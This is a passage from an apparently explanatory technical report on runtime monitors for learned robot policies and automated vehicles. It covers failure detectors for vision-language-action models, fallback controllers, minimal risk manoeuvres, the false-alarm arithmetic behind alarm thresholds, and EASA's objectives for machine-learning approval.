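| 100 | 0.10 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 18.8 |

Doubling the task length nearly quadruples the number in the last column. A network that agrees with recorded demonstrations 99.9% of the time can therefore still do badly on a long task.

If the network always gets back on course within five steps, each mistake causes at most five wrong steps, so a 100-step task has about 0.5 wrong steps on average, and that number grows only in proportion to the task's length. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, a training method that supplies the missing examples. The network controls the machine, an expert labels the situations it gets into with the right actions, and engineers retrain the network on these labeled examples.

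Feedback can also cancel errors. If TaxiNet, the network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline, is wrong by 1 metre to the left in one frame and 1 metre to the right in the next, the aircraft hardly moves before later images correct its course. A persistent error is worse because feedback does not cancel it. If the network always places the aircraft 1 metre too far left, the controller steers until the estimate is zero, and the aircraft taxis 1 metre to the right of the centreline. An OOD monitor would not detect this error because the images there are ordinary.

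The feedback loop also affects how engineers set up a monitor. The controller's own runs differ from the demonstrations even when they succeed, so a threshold based only on demonstrations can produce more false alarms than intended. Engineers can avoid this by setting the threshold on the controller's own successful runs. The monitor must also be fast, because a delay in computing the next action can itself disturb the robot's motion and lead to unfamiliar states (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026, *VLA-FAIL*).

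### Early monitors for learned drivers

Researchers met both problems in one of the first learned driving systems. ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau developed at Carnegie Mellon University from the late 1980s, was a small neural network that steered a van from camera images. It learned by watching a person drive. Because the person stayed in the lane, Pomerleau shifted the recorded images sideways to simulate the view from a van that was out of position, and paired them with the steering that would bring it back.

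Pomerleau also added a way to estimate the network's reliability, described in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1992). Extra outputs were trained to reconstruct the camera image from the same internal values that the network used for steering. A poor reconstruction suggested that these values did not represent the current road well and that the steering was less trustworthy. Pomerleau trained separate networks for different types of road and used reconstruction quality to choose which one steered. This is an early form of the reconstruction error that autoencoder monitors use today.

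Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, combined this idea with cautious driving. Their robot used one network to predict from camera images whether a planned movement would cause a collision, and an autoencoder to check whether the image was familiar. In familiar surroundings the robot relied on the prediction and travelled 50% faster than a safe baseline. In unfamiliar ones it returned to the safe behaviour and collected images for further training. A false alarm therefore slowed the robot but did not stop it, and false alarms would become less frequent as the training data grew.

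Both methods judge one image at a time. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, accumulated evidence over several inputs. Their monitor gives each input a conformal p-value, which is low if few calibration inputs are as unusual, and combines the p-values into a running product. In a simplified version of the test, each frame multiplies the product by

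0.5 / √p

A typical p-value of 0.5 multiplies the running product by 0.71, and a p-value of 0.04 multiplies it by 2.5. A monitor with a 1% limit on single frames would not flag a frame with p = 0.04, but six such frames in a row raise the product from 1 to 244. If the inputs are ordinary and the p-values are independent, the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so 100 could serve as the threshold.

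Cai and Koutsoukos tested their method in a driving simulator, on an emergency braking system and on a network that steered a car from camera images. They reported few false alarms and short delays. Real frames are not independent, however, so one odd but harmless scene, such as a mural beside the road, can lower the p-values of many successive frames. Multiplying those p-values then counts the same evidence repeatedly.

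An input monitor would still miss the persistent one-metre error in TaxiNet. In *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2020) added several different monitors to TaxiNet, following the ASTM standard for supervising complex functions. In their demonstration, the system kept the aircraft safe even when the network was defective. Taxiing suits this approach because engineers can state the safety requirement in metres and measure the aircraft's position independently of the camera. Most household robot tasks have neither a safety requirement that can be stated this way nor an independent measurement to check it against.

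### What monitors for robot policies measure

Roboticists use the word "policy" for a model that chooses a robot's actions. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which output movements based on camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction such as "put the knife in the bowl". Most plan a short series of movements, called an action chunk, carry out the first few and then plan again.

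It is hard to mark a single movement as right or wrong, because a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. Researchers therefore usually label the whole run as a success or a failure, and count how many failed runs a monitor detects and how many successful runs it interrupts.

Sentinel, from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), has a separate detector for each of two kinds of failure. One detects erratic behaviour by comparing successive action chunks. If a robot plans 16 movements and carries out 8 before replanning, the last 8 of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. A robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right produces plans that disagree. A single pair of plans can also disagree by chance when both routes are good, so the detector samples many plans each time and compares their distributions. It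 adds up the differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total is higher than in nearly all successful runs.

The other detector handles failures in which the robot's actions are consistent but wrong, such as stalling or putting an object in the wrong place. It gives a vision-language model a video of the run so far, a description of the task and the time limit, and asks whether the robot is failing. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, the consistency check alone caught 44% of them, and both detectors together caught 93%.

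*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* reports a test on a real mobile robot that had to push a chair into place. The monitor, Sentinel, detected all 10 failed runs and raised a false alarm in 1 of 10 successful ones. These samples are small, and a monitor that detects 80% of failures in the long run would still catch all 10 in about one test in nine. Each policy in these experiments was also trained for a single task, and only the monitor received a written description of the task.

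VLA-FAIL, which appeared in June 2026, replaces both detectors with ones that need less computation. Its consistency check compares one pair of overlapping plans and divides the disagreement by how far the robot is about to move. A difference of 2 centimetres therefore counts for 0.1 in a 20-centimetre movement and 0.5 in a careful 4-centimetre one. The check averages the score over time so that one change of plan does not trigger an alarm. The other check, a form of OOD detection, measures the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's internal features and those for its training data. Together, the two checks add 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step.

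Seligmann and colleagues tested two VLAs, X-VLA and the larger π0.5, on six real tasks. The two checks caught different failures. When π0.5 handled blocks, the feature distance detected 3% of the failed runs and the consistency check detected 82%. When X-VLA worked with a drawer, the feature distance detected 96% and the consistency check 40%. The table gives the combined monitor's results on five of the tasks.

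| Task | X-VLA: failures detected / false alarms | π0.5: failures detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52% / 0% | 82% / 14% |
| Drawer | 96% / 7% | 69% / 33% |
| Kitchen | 100% / 14% | 89% / 12% |
| Stack T | 89% / 0% | 66% / 0% |
| Mixer | 92% / 17% | 33% / 0% |

Part of this variation comes from the thresholds, which the researchers set using 20 successful runs and a 5% target for each check. With so few runs, a new run has to score higher than all 20 to count as abnormal at that level, so one odd success can raise the threshold enough that the check misses many failures. Some of the false-alarm rates are also based on very few runs. For X-VLA on the Stack T task, only about 2% of the remaining test runs were successes, which is probably a single run.

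Two monitors from October 2026 assess the robot's proposed movements and its progress. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor trained on both successful and failed runs. One part estimates from the current images whether the run is failing. The other predicts how the scene will look, represented as internal features, after the robot makes the proposed movements, and estimates the risk in that predicted scene. The prediction does depend on the movements, since the monitor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when the researchers substituted movements from another run of the same task. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs detected and the share of successful runs not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

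In one simulated test of a policy called OpenVLA, ReAP detected 62 of 75 failures and raised false alarms in 21 of 75 successful runs. With another policy, π0, it detected 51 of 60 failures and raised 3 false alarms in 90 successful runs. On a real two-armed robot, with 40 test runs per task, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.80 for picking up cubes and 0.90 for stacking plates.

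The other October monitor estimates the robot's progress from the policy's internal values. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) recorded these values in π0.5 during successful demonstrations and fitted a linear formula that predicts from them what fraction of the task remains. In operation, the monitor compares this fraction with the one expected from the elapsed time, and raises an alarm if the robot is behind by more than a threshold. For example, if successful runs take 20 seconds on average, a quarter of the task should remain after 15 seconds. If the formula gives 0.6, the robot is behind by 0.35.

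In 600 simulated runs, the method detected 64% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%. On a real Franka arm with six tasks, Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.78 for telling failing moments from normal ones, although the six values they list average 0.72. The AUC was highest for moving an open bag of candy, at 0.92, and lowest for pouring coffee beans, at 0.26, which is far worse than guessing. Spilled beans cover few pixels, and the pouring movement can look normal while they spill. However, the AUC for pouring rose to 0.84 when the researchers left that task out of the monitor's training. With 20 runs per task, such a large change suggests that the figures for individual tasks are unreliable.

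### How early the alarms come

An alarm is most useful if it comes before the robot fails, but few tests measure how early alarms come. In the failed chair runs, Sentinel raised its alarm an average of 9.6 seconds after the start of the run. Its developers say that it detects failures as they happen and does not aim to predict them. Most of the delay in such a system can come from the vision-language model. GPT-4o, which is now an old model, took 14 seconds on average to answer in the simulated box-closing and real chair tests. VLA-FAIL's developers combine speed and precision into one score, which cannot be converted into seconds. By that score, the feature distance usually warned earlier than the consistency check.

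The progress monitor's design makes its alarms late. Its formula should never put the remaining fraction above 1, so after 10% of the usual time the robot can be at most 0.1 behind schedule. With a threshold of 0.3, no alarm would be possible in the first 30% of a normal run. In the simulated tests, the monitor had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through the run and 19% by halfway. Its alarms came 60% of the way through on average. This may be soon enough for a robot that is stuck, but not for one about to knock over a glass.

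In Liu and colleagues' tests, ReAP raised its alarm before the failure began by an average of 8% of the run with OpenVLA and 5% with π0, counting only the failures it detected. In runs of 535 frames, that is about 43 and 24 frames. The figures are approximate because another AI model marked the start of each failure from images, and the averages include some alarms that came too late.

| Monitor | Test | Failures detected | False alarms | Time of alarm |
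|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Real mobile robot, chair pushing | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s after the start |
| VLA-FAIL | Six real tasks, two VLAs | 33% to 100% | 0% to 33% | Not reported in seconds |
| ReAP with OpenVLA | Simulated tasks | 62 of 75 | 21 of 75 | 8% of the run before the failure began |
| ReAP with π0 | Simulated tasks | 51 of 60 | 3 of 90 | 5% of the run before the failure began |
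| Progress Probes | Six simulated tasks | 64% | 5% | 60% of the way through the run |

The rows come from different robots, tasks and thresholds, so they can't be used to rank the monitors. ReAP's counts come from a single threshold setting, while its times are averages over several.

### Why many monitors now predict failure

All four monitors check for signs that the task is failing, and only VLA-FAIL also measures unfamiliarity directly. The main reason is that a policy can succeed in unfamiliar situations. In a test of Sentinel, two simulated robots had to close boxes of sizes and shapes outside the training data, and they still succeeded in 41% of the runs. Three monitors that compared camera images with those from successful runs flagged every run, including all the successes. Sentinel's consistency check detected 99% of the failures and flagged only 7% of the successes.

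The same objection applies to person and runway detectors, but it is stronger for general-purpose robots because people buy them for tasks their makers did not try in advance. An OOD monitor trained on three tasks may flag all of a fourth as anomalous. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this effect by training monitors on three simulated tasks and testing them on three others. Two monitors that judged only image novelty had an AUC of about 0.66, compared with about 0.88 when trained on all six tasks. The progress monitor's AUC barely changed, at 0.90 compared with 0.91.

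Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, found a similar pattern with a monitor that learns from failed runs. A failed run is mostly normal behaviour. A robot may pick up a carrot correctly and fail only when it puts the carrot down, so labelling every moment as a failure teaches the monitor to score good movements as failures. Their method requires only that the most suspicious moment of a failed run score higher than the most suspicious moment of a successful one, and that scores be higher after the failure seems to begin than before. In simulated runs of OpenVLA, the monitor's balanced accuracy was 0.85 on familiar tasks and 0.83 on new ones. With the Mahalanobis distance, balanced accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51, which is close to guessing. On a real xArm 6 robot, the new monitor scored 0.91 and 0.97 on new tasks in two test suites.

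Other results are less clear. In a different simulated benchmark from the same paper, a nearest-neighbour OOD score reached 0.70 on new tasks, compared with 0.71 for the new monitor. ReAP scored only 0.68 on tasks outside its training, compared with 0.66 for a method based on novelty. Learning from failures helps most when new failures resemble old ones, so a monitor trained on dropped and misplaced objects may be poor at detecting that a robot has left a stove on.

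Failed runs are also hard to collect and sometimes dangerous. Sentinel, VLA-FAIL and the progress monitor don't need them because they learn only from successes, but they rely on the assumption that failure shows up as inconsistent plans, unusual features or slow progress. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that confidently stops, or ignores its instruction, can pass both of VLA-FAIL's checks. All three monitors could miss a robot that is asked for the blue cup and smoothly fetches the red one, because it moves consistently through familiar scenes and finishes on time.

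### Operating domains for robots that accept any instruction

An ODD monitor would seem to offer a simpler safeguard, but it needs a specification, and a general-purpose robot's operating conditions include whatever people ask it to do. With 20 actions, 50 objects and 100 places to put them, there are already

20 × 50 × 100 = 100,000

possible instructions, before anyone varies the lighting or the wording. The limits also depend on the task. A speed that is safe for carrying a closed bag of coffee is too fast for an open one, and no standard sensor reports whether a bag is open.

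An ODD is also supposed to describe conditions in which the system works. The policies that Liu and colleagues tested on their real robot succeeded in 50% to 75% of runs, even though they had trained a separate version for each task. Knowing that such a policy is within its tested conditions does little to predict whether its next attempt will succeed.

Some limits remain easy to write because they hold for every instruction. Engineers can restrict the robot's workspace, speed, force and load, and require it to stop when a person comes too close. Ordinary sensors can check most of these. Such an ODD limits the harm a wrong movement can do, but it does not show whether the robot can carry out the instruction.

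One proposal is to write the limits on tasks in plain language. AutoRT, a system that Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues presented in 2024 for directing a fleet of robots at Google DeepMind, used language models to suggest tasks and check them against a "robot constitution". Its rules excluded tasks that involved people, animals or sharp objects, or that needed two arms, since the robots had one. These rules work much like an ODD for instructions. But a learned model has to interpret them, and it may miss that "clear the table" involves a knife, just as a learned fog detector in a car's ODD monitor may miss fog.

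Another approach is to restrict what the robot can do and leave the wording open. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes a planner that turns an instruction into a sequence of skills from a fixed library, and uses estimates of each skill's chance of success to choose among possible sequences. If five skills each succeed 90% of the time and the failures are independent, the whole sequence succeeds with a probability of

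0.9⁵ = 0.59

so a robot could decline the instruction or ask for help before it moves. Engineers can test a fixed library skill by skill, which they cannot do for every possible sentence. This gives up some of the flexibility that makes VLAs attractive, and the estimates are themselves learned, so they too can be wrong in a kitchen unlike those in the training data.

Developers can also define the domain by testing. LIBERO-Plus, the simulated benchmark that Seligmann and colleagues used, varies the conditions of standard tasks to test when policies fail. A manufacturer could run similar tests on its own robot and approve only the combinations of task and conditions in which the robot succeeds often enough. A robot restricted to a list of approved tasks, with limits for each, would be closer to a car feature with an ODD than to a robot that accepts any instruction. For requests outside the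 list, the robot would have to refuse, ask a person to supervise, or rely on a failure monitor whose performance on new tasks is uncertain.

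## What should happen when a monitor raises an alarm?

A monitor reduces risk only if its alarm leads to a response that is safer than carrying on. The response can range from ignoring one image to stopping the vehicle. The right choice depends mostly on which parts of the system still work and how much time is left.

A near-accident in May 2016 shows the difference between an alarm and a response. A student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 fighter jet over Arizona, and the jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice in the cockpit warned about the altitude and an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio, but the pilot was unconscious and could not respond. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system then took control, levelled the wings and pulled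 the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### Discarding outputs and tightening the limits

The mildest response is to ignore the model's output for the rejected image, which works if the vehicle can wait for a better one. A drone looking for people on a landing pad can hover until the monitor accepts new images. If the landing remains blocked, Torens and colleagues suggest using another landing site, asking a pilot for help, or hovering and checking again later. They warn that these options can run out, for instance if the same problem affects several sites.

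Software must not treat a discarded output as an empty one. Suppose a drone's software deletes the detector's boxes for a rejected image, and the landing logic takes an image without boxes to mean that the pad is clear. The alarm would then make the drone more likely to land on someone. In addition to "clear" and "occupied", the landing logic needs an "unknown" state that also prevents landing.

If the problem lasts, the vehicle may be able to continue under tighter limits. Colwell's 2018 University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposed that an automated car keep a copy of its ODD in software and shrink it when a component fails. A typical case is a sensor fault that shortens the distance at which the car can detect obstacles. The car can then keep driving wherever its remaining capabilities are sufficient. Colwell implemented the design on the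 university's research vehicle as a proof of concept.

Engineers can calculate a new speed limit from a known detection range. An OOD alarm is harder to translate into a limit because it often shows only that an image is unusual, not which capability the car has lost. In that case, slowing down is a general precaution, and engineers cannot calculate how much the car should slow down.

Designers have to choose the response before they build the vehicle, because it determines which hardware must survive a fault. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* distinguishes between continuing normally, driving with reduced capability, and only carrying out a stopping manoeuvre. It also checks sensor coverage separately for each region around the vehicle. A car that has to pull onto the shoulder must still detect traffic beside and behind it, even if its forward sensors work.

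### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a capable controller that engineers cannot fully verify with a simpler one that they can. A monitor supervises the system, and a switch gives control to the simpler controller when necessary. ASTM F3269, the aviation standard for supervising complex functions, follows this pattern. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) lists the standard's typical responses for a drone as ending the flight or loitering. In a swarm, the other drones also need information about why one has dropped out, so the paper proposes sharing each drone's health data and replanning the mission for the whole group.

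The main advantage of Simplex is that its safety guarantee does not depend on how the capable controller works. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can therefore change that controller, for example by retraining a network, without verifying the safety mechanism again. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the capable controller.

The standard leaves the choice of threshold to designers. Torens and colleagues note that it contains only general guidance on thresholds and no requirements for when or how to switch. An example from Hobbs and colleagues shows why the choice is difficult. A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour still satisfies the rule against hitting the wall, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to check whether the backup controller could still prevent a violation, and switch to it before that becomes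 impossible.

If an input monitor rejects the camera images, the backup controller cannot rely on those images either. An aircraft that follows a runway centreline by camera then needs another source of position data, or a backup manoeuvre that works without it, such as braking to a stop. Torens and colleagues describe a taxiing system that can switch to a different neural network when dirt or blur degrades the first one's performance. Switching helps only if the second network performs better on the same images.

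### Keeping a fallback within reach

A fallback can create a new hazard if the vehicle starts it in the wrong place. A drone that lands as soon as its vision fails might come down on a busy road. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, present a controller that keeps a safe fallback available throughout normal operation. (MPC is model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out only the first step.)

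Engineers first identify "recovery sets", which are sets of states in which the vehicle can remain safe without the learned perception. A drone that has landed in a field is in such a state because it no longer needs to detect obstacles. At every step, the controller makes one plan that pursues the task using the camera-based estimates and another that leads to a recovery set using only measurements that would still be usable if perception failed, such as speed.

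Both plans must begin with the same action. The drone carries out that action and plans again. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the drone has already completed the first step of the fallback plan and can continue with the rest. If the controller chose a fallback only after the alarm, a safe one might no longer exist.

Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that had to cross a road and could land safely on either side. Their controller slowed the drone and kept it able to land on the near side until it had found a plan for landing on the far side. Only then did the drone cross. A comparison controller started looking for a landing plan after the vision system had failed, and the drone crash-landed on the road.

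The researchers also simulated a taxiing aircraft whose network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings. The weather could worsen during a run, and the aircraft braked to a stop if the monitor raised an alarm. They used 100 runs to set the alarm threshold and 900 to test it. When the threshold allowed the monitor to miss up to 10% of perception faults, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that the monitor stopped would otherwise have failed, and the remaining stops were unnecessary.

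Engineers set the threshold using a form of conformal calibration on recorded perception faults. To limit missed faults to 5%, they need at least 20 runs in which perception failed. With fewer, only a monitor that always raises an alarm meets the limit. The guarantee weakens if conditions differ from those in the recorded runs, and it depends on the remaining instruments being accurate.

### Handing over to a human

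A human can be a good fallback if one is available with enough time and information to act. In the German Aerospace Center's design, the pilot takes over when the drone leaves its ODD. Torens and colleagues add that pilots should train for such exits.

A driverless vehicle may call a remote operator instead. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that reaches a construction site outside its ODD. The connection fails while an operator is steering the car through the site by radio. The operator can no longer control the car, and the automated driving system was not designed to drive there. Extra radio links make a failure less likely, but they depend on a phone network that the manufacturer cannot control.

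Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote driving only where the car could stop with acceptable risk if it lost the connection. In their example, both the automated system and the remote-driving system can handle a motorway with an 80 km/h limit, but only the remote-driving system can handle rain and stop safely in it. Neither can handle snow. The car therefore drives itself in dry weather, an operator may drive it remotely in rain, and nobody may drive it remotely in snow, even if the radio link is excellent.

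This rules out using remote operators wherever automation fails. It also requires an on-board stopping system that works in conditions too difficult for the automated driving system. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that such a system would count as level 4 automation, since no driver could take over from it. Their proposal is a concept illustrated with examples, and it has not been tested on a vehicle.

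### When stopping is dangerous

If nobody can take over, an automated car should reach a minimal risk condition. SAE International defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The manoeuvre that leads to it is called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

A "minimal" risk may still be unacceptable. A car stopped in a motorway lane, for example, may be stable but in serious danger. Brettin and colleagues argue that a manoeuvre should not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre if the vehicle performs it without analysing its surroundings. They also point out that SAE's standard gives stopping in the lane as an example of failure mitigation, which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition.

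Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated what happens behind a remotely driven car that loses its connection and brakes to a standstill. They took about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of a straight city street, each with one vehicle following another. The following driver reacted after a set time, then braked at 3.41 m/s², which is between ordinary and emergency braking. The table gives the share of scenes that ended in a rear-end collision.

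| Following driver's reaction time | Front car brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Front car brakes at 1.71 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1.0 s | 8% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27% | 6% |
| 2.0 s | 49% | 19% |
| 2.5 s | 65% | 37% |

Road designers use a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, and one study the paper cites uses 2 seconds for the great majority of drivers. With a second model of driver behaviour, the collision rate at 2.5 seconds rose to 86%.

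These figures do not predict how often crashes would occur, because many scenes are successive moments from the same pair of vehicles and the simulated drivers never swerved or braked harder. The simulation does show that stopping can cause a collision at ordinary following distances. The danger is greater when the driver behind sees no reason for the front car to brake, whether it brakes because of a lost connection or a false alarm from an input monitor.

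Gentler braking reduces the risk of being hit from behind but increases the risk of hitting something ahead. A car that can still steer and perceive its surroundings has better options, such as pulling over or continuing slowly to a safer place. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, and even a drone may be safer staying in the air. When Sinha and colleagues simulated a vision failure during a drone's landing approach, the fallback was to abort the landing and fly away.

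### How early the alarm has to come

A car that has to stop before it reaches a limit needs to recognise the limit from a distance. If v is its speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration, the stopping distance is

d = v × t + v² / 2a

At 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a delay of 1 second and braking at 3 m/s², this gives

d = 25 × 1 + 25² / (2 × 3) = 25 + 104 = 129 m

The delay runs from the first sensor reading to the moment the brakes act. A deceleration of 3 m/s² is typical of normal city driving, while emergency braking reaches about 6 m/s².

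| Delay | Deceleration | Stopping distance from 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 3 m/s² | 129 m |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 77 m |
| 2.5 s | 3 m/s² | 167 m |
| 2.5 s | 6 m/s² | 115 m |

If the ODD excludes dense fog, the car in the first row has to detect a fog bank from at least 129 metres away. If its monitor detects fog only once the car is in it, the car spends more than nine seconds stopping in conditions its perception was not designed for. Engineers can use weather reports or warnings from other vehicles to detect the fog earlier. They can also set the ODD limit at lighter fog, so that perception still works well enough during the stop.

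The same formula gives the speed limit for a car with a damaged sensor. Suppose the sensor now detects obstacles only up to 60 metres away. With a 1-second delay and braking at 3 m/s², the car can stop within that distance only if

v + v² / 6 ≤ 60

which limits its speed to about 16 m/s, or 58 km/h. Colwell's method of shrinking the ODD could apply such a limit automatically. The calculation covers stationary obstacles but not, for example, a car approaching on the same side of the road.

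### How many alarms are false

A false rejection every seven seconds, the result of a 1% limit at 15 frames a second, may be harmless if the system only discards the frame, but a car cannot brake that often. A common remedy is to respond only after several rejections in a row. If frames were independent, the chance that three particular successive frames would all be rejected would be

0.01³ = 0.000001

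or one in a million. At 15 frames a second, a million frames last about 18.5 hours.

Successive frames are not independent, however, because a shadow or an odd patch of ground that triggers one rejection is usually still in view a fifteenth of a second later. Suppose the monitor still rejects 1% of ordinary frames overall, but after each rejected frame there is a 90% chance that the next is rejected too. Rejections then come in bursts of ten frames on average, and 81% of the bursts last at least three frames. Three rejections in a row would occur about every 82 seconds instead of every 18.5 hours. Engineers therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate on continuous recordings rather than calculate it from single images.

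Waiting for several rejections also delays real alarms. If a monitor rejects each foggy frame with a probability of 60%, independently of the others, three rejections in a row take nine frames on average. This 0.6-second delay adds 15 metres to the stopping distance of a car travelling at 25 m/s.

As with single images, most alarms for whole trips can be false if real danger is rare. Suppose that on 10 of 10,000 trips, a car meets conditions that would make its perception fail dangerously. The monitor raises an alarm on 95% of those trips and 1% of the others.

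| | Trips | Trips with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conditions | 10 | 9.5 |
| Ordinary conditions | 9,990 | 99.9 |

The monitor misses only one dangerous trip in 20, but about 91% of its alarms are false, or 10.5 false alarms for every correct one. A response therefore reduces harm overall only if it prevents more than 10.5 times as much harm after a correct alarm as it causes after a false one. Slowing down slightly may easily meet this condition, while an abrupt stop on a motorway may not. This favours a staged response, in which the car slows down at the first alarm and stops only if the alarm continues or a second measurement confirms it. Slowing down first also shortens the distance the car would need to stop.

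### When the learned component may take over again

A vehicle operating close to a limit can cross it repeatedly within a short time. Brettin and colleagues give the example of an ODD that requires humidity below 90% when the humidity is about 90%. Small changes in humidity could then switch the automated system on and off repeatedly. Each switch can disturb the vehicle's motion, and a human who is supposed to take over may not know whether the system is in control.

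One solution is to make the condition for returning stricter than the condition for leaving. For example, the drone could stop relying on its person detector below 20 metres and resume only above 25. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) uses two levels of safety. The backup controller keeps control until the system reaches a state much safer than the minimum required.

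The return condition can also take account of how quickly the situation is changing. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), a neural controller gets control back only if another switch is unlikely for at least m time steps. If h is the remaining safety margin, h′ its rate of change and η the length of a time step, the main condition is

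h ≥ m × η × |h′|

Suppose the margin is the drone's height above its 20-metre limit, each time step lasts 0.1 seconds and m is 50. If the drone's height is changing by 1 metre per second, it must be at least 5 metres above the limit. At 2 metres per second, it must be at least 10 metres above. A second condition is that the system would stay within its permitted range for m steps whatever the controller did.

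This rule for returning does not have to be perfect, because the original switching rule still protects the system. Returning too early only leads to another switch. A stricter rule would prevent more of these switches but could leave the backup controller in control longer than necessary.

Such a rule works for altitude, which the drone can measure without the camera. It is less suitable for an alarm about the images. If tape or dirt on the lens causes the alarm, a few normal-looking frames are weak evidence that the problem has gone, so someone should inspect the camera before relying on the detector again. The method of Sinha and colleagues is stricter and does not allow a return to normal operation after an alarm.

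Permanently shutting down a learned component is easy to verify but can make the system unusable. Torens and colleagues ask whether the component should be allowed to restart. If restarting is not allowed and the component's inputs often leave the ODD, the aircraft will often be unable to complete its mission. Designers would then need a more reliable model, a backup that performs almost as well, or a narrower range of uses.

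### Showing that the whole response works

A manufacturer also has to show that the steps from measurement to manoeuvre work together. Loba and colleagues do this with a safety argument, a structured set of claims, each supported by evidence. For their automated trucks, which must not operate in heavy snowfall, the top claim is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. The supporting claims are that the truck determines the conditions correctly, classifies the exit correctly and then carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

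The general template that Loba and colleagues adapted for the trucks had no claim about the manoeuvre. They added one, and they treat its absence as a sign that the template needs correcting. Without this claim, an argument could demonstrate excellent monitoring without showing that the truck stops.

All three steps have to succeed. If a truck recognises heavy snow 95% of the time, then correctly classifies the exit 99% of the time and completes the manoeuvre 98% of the time, it responds properly in

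0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.92

or 92% of cases. Improving the manoeuvre to 100% would raise this only to 94%, because most of the failures come from missed snow.

Loba and colleagues propose tracking the rate of missed snowfall while the trucks are in service, along with the share of triggered manoeuvres that end in a minimal risk condition. If this success rate falls below its threshold, engineers may have to improve the manoeuvre. The paper illustrates the method but reports no fleet data.

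The success rate can be high while the trucks are unsafe, because it counts only manoeuvres that have started. A truck that fails to notice snow and drives on does not lower the rate. To measure how often this happens, engineers need an independent weather record, such as data from roadside stations, because the truck's own log would show nothing unusual. A truck that stops in its lane and is then hit from behind also counts as a success, unless engineers record what happens after the stop.

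## What do safety authorities ask for?

Europe's aviation regulator asks developers for both kinds of input monitor, but so far only in non-binding guidance. Europe's rules for automated road vehicles are binding and require a vehicle to recognise the limits of its ODD and stop safely when it reaches them, but they do not require it to compare sensor data with training data.

### The aviation objectives

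EASA's 2024 concept paper, Issue 02, sets out numbered objectives for companies seeking approval for systems that use machine learning. Six of these objectives directly concern input monitoring.

| Objective | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| DA-02 | Write requirements for monitoring the ODD, detecting OOD inputs and recording data |
| DA-03 | Define the ODD's parameters and trace them to those of the whole system's operational domain |
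| EXP-05 | Enable the system to check that its inputs are within the ODD, in both range and distribution |
| EXP-19 | Tell the user about unsafe operating conditions in time for a response |
| SRM-01 | Decide whether the remaining risk calls for an extra layer of protection |
| SRM-02 | Provide that layer if it is needed |

EASA says in the foreword that the paper is neither definitive nor detailed guidance. It can still affect projects, because EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that settles a technical question for one certification.

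DA-02 lists ODD monitoring and OOD detection as separate items, so a developer who provides only one has not met the objective. The developer must write requirements for the component that contains the model. For the landing drone, one requirement might be that the monitor raises an alarm within half a second of the drone descending below 20 metres, where the developer chooses both numbers. Under a related objective, DA-07, specialists then review whether the ODD's parameters, ranges and interdependencies are correct and complete.

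In DA-03, EASA asks developers to connect each ODD parameter to the operational domain "when applicable", because some parameters have no counterpart at the aircraft level. EASA's examples include a camera's brightness and contrast and the blur caused by vibration. Such parameters make it less clear which of the two monitors should check what. The German Aerospace Center's drone checks image brightness in its OOD monitor, but a developer following EASA's notes could list brightness as an ODD parameter and check it in the ODD monitor. The check would be the same, except that the developer would have to justify the limit in the specification instead of fitting it to the training images.

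The ODD is usually narrower than the operational domain, but EASA allows a few of its ranges to be wider if this improves the model. For example, engineers might train a detector on images taken from heights of up to 120 metres, although the aircraft may fly only up to 100. At 110 metres the ODD monitor should not raise an alert, because the detector is within its design conditions, so a separate check has to warn that the aircraft is too high.

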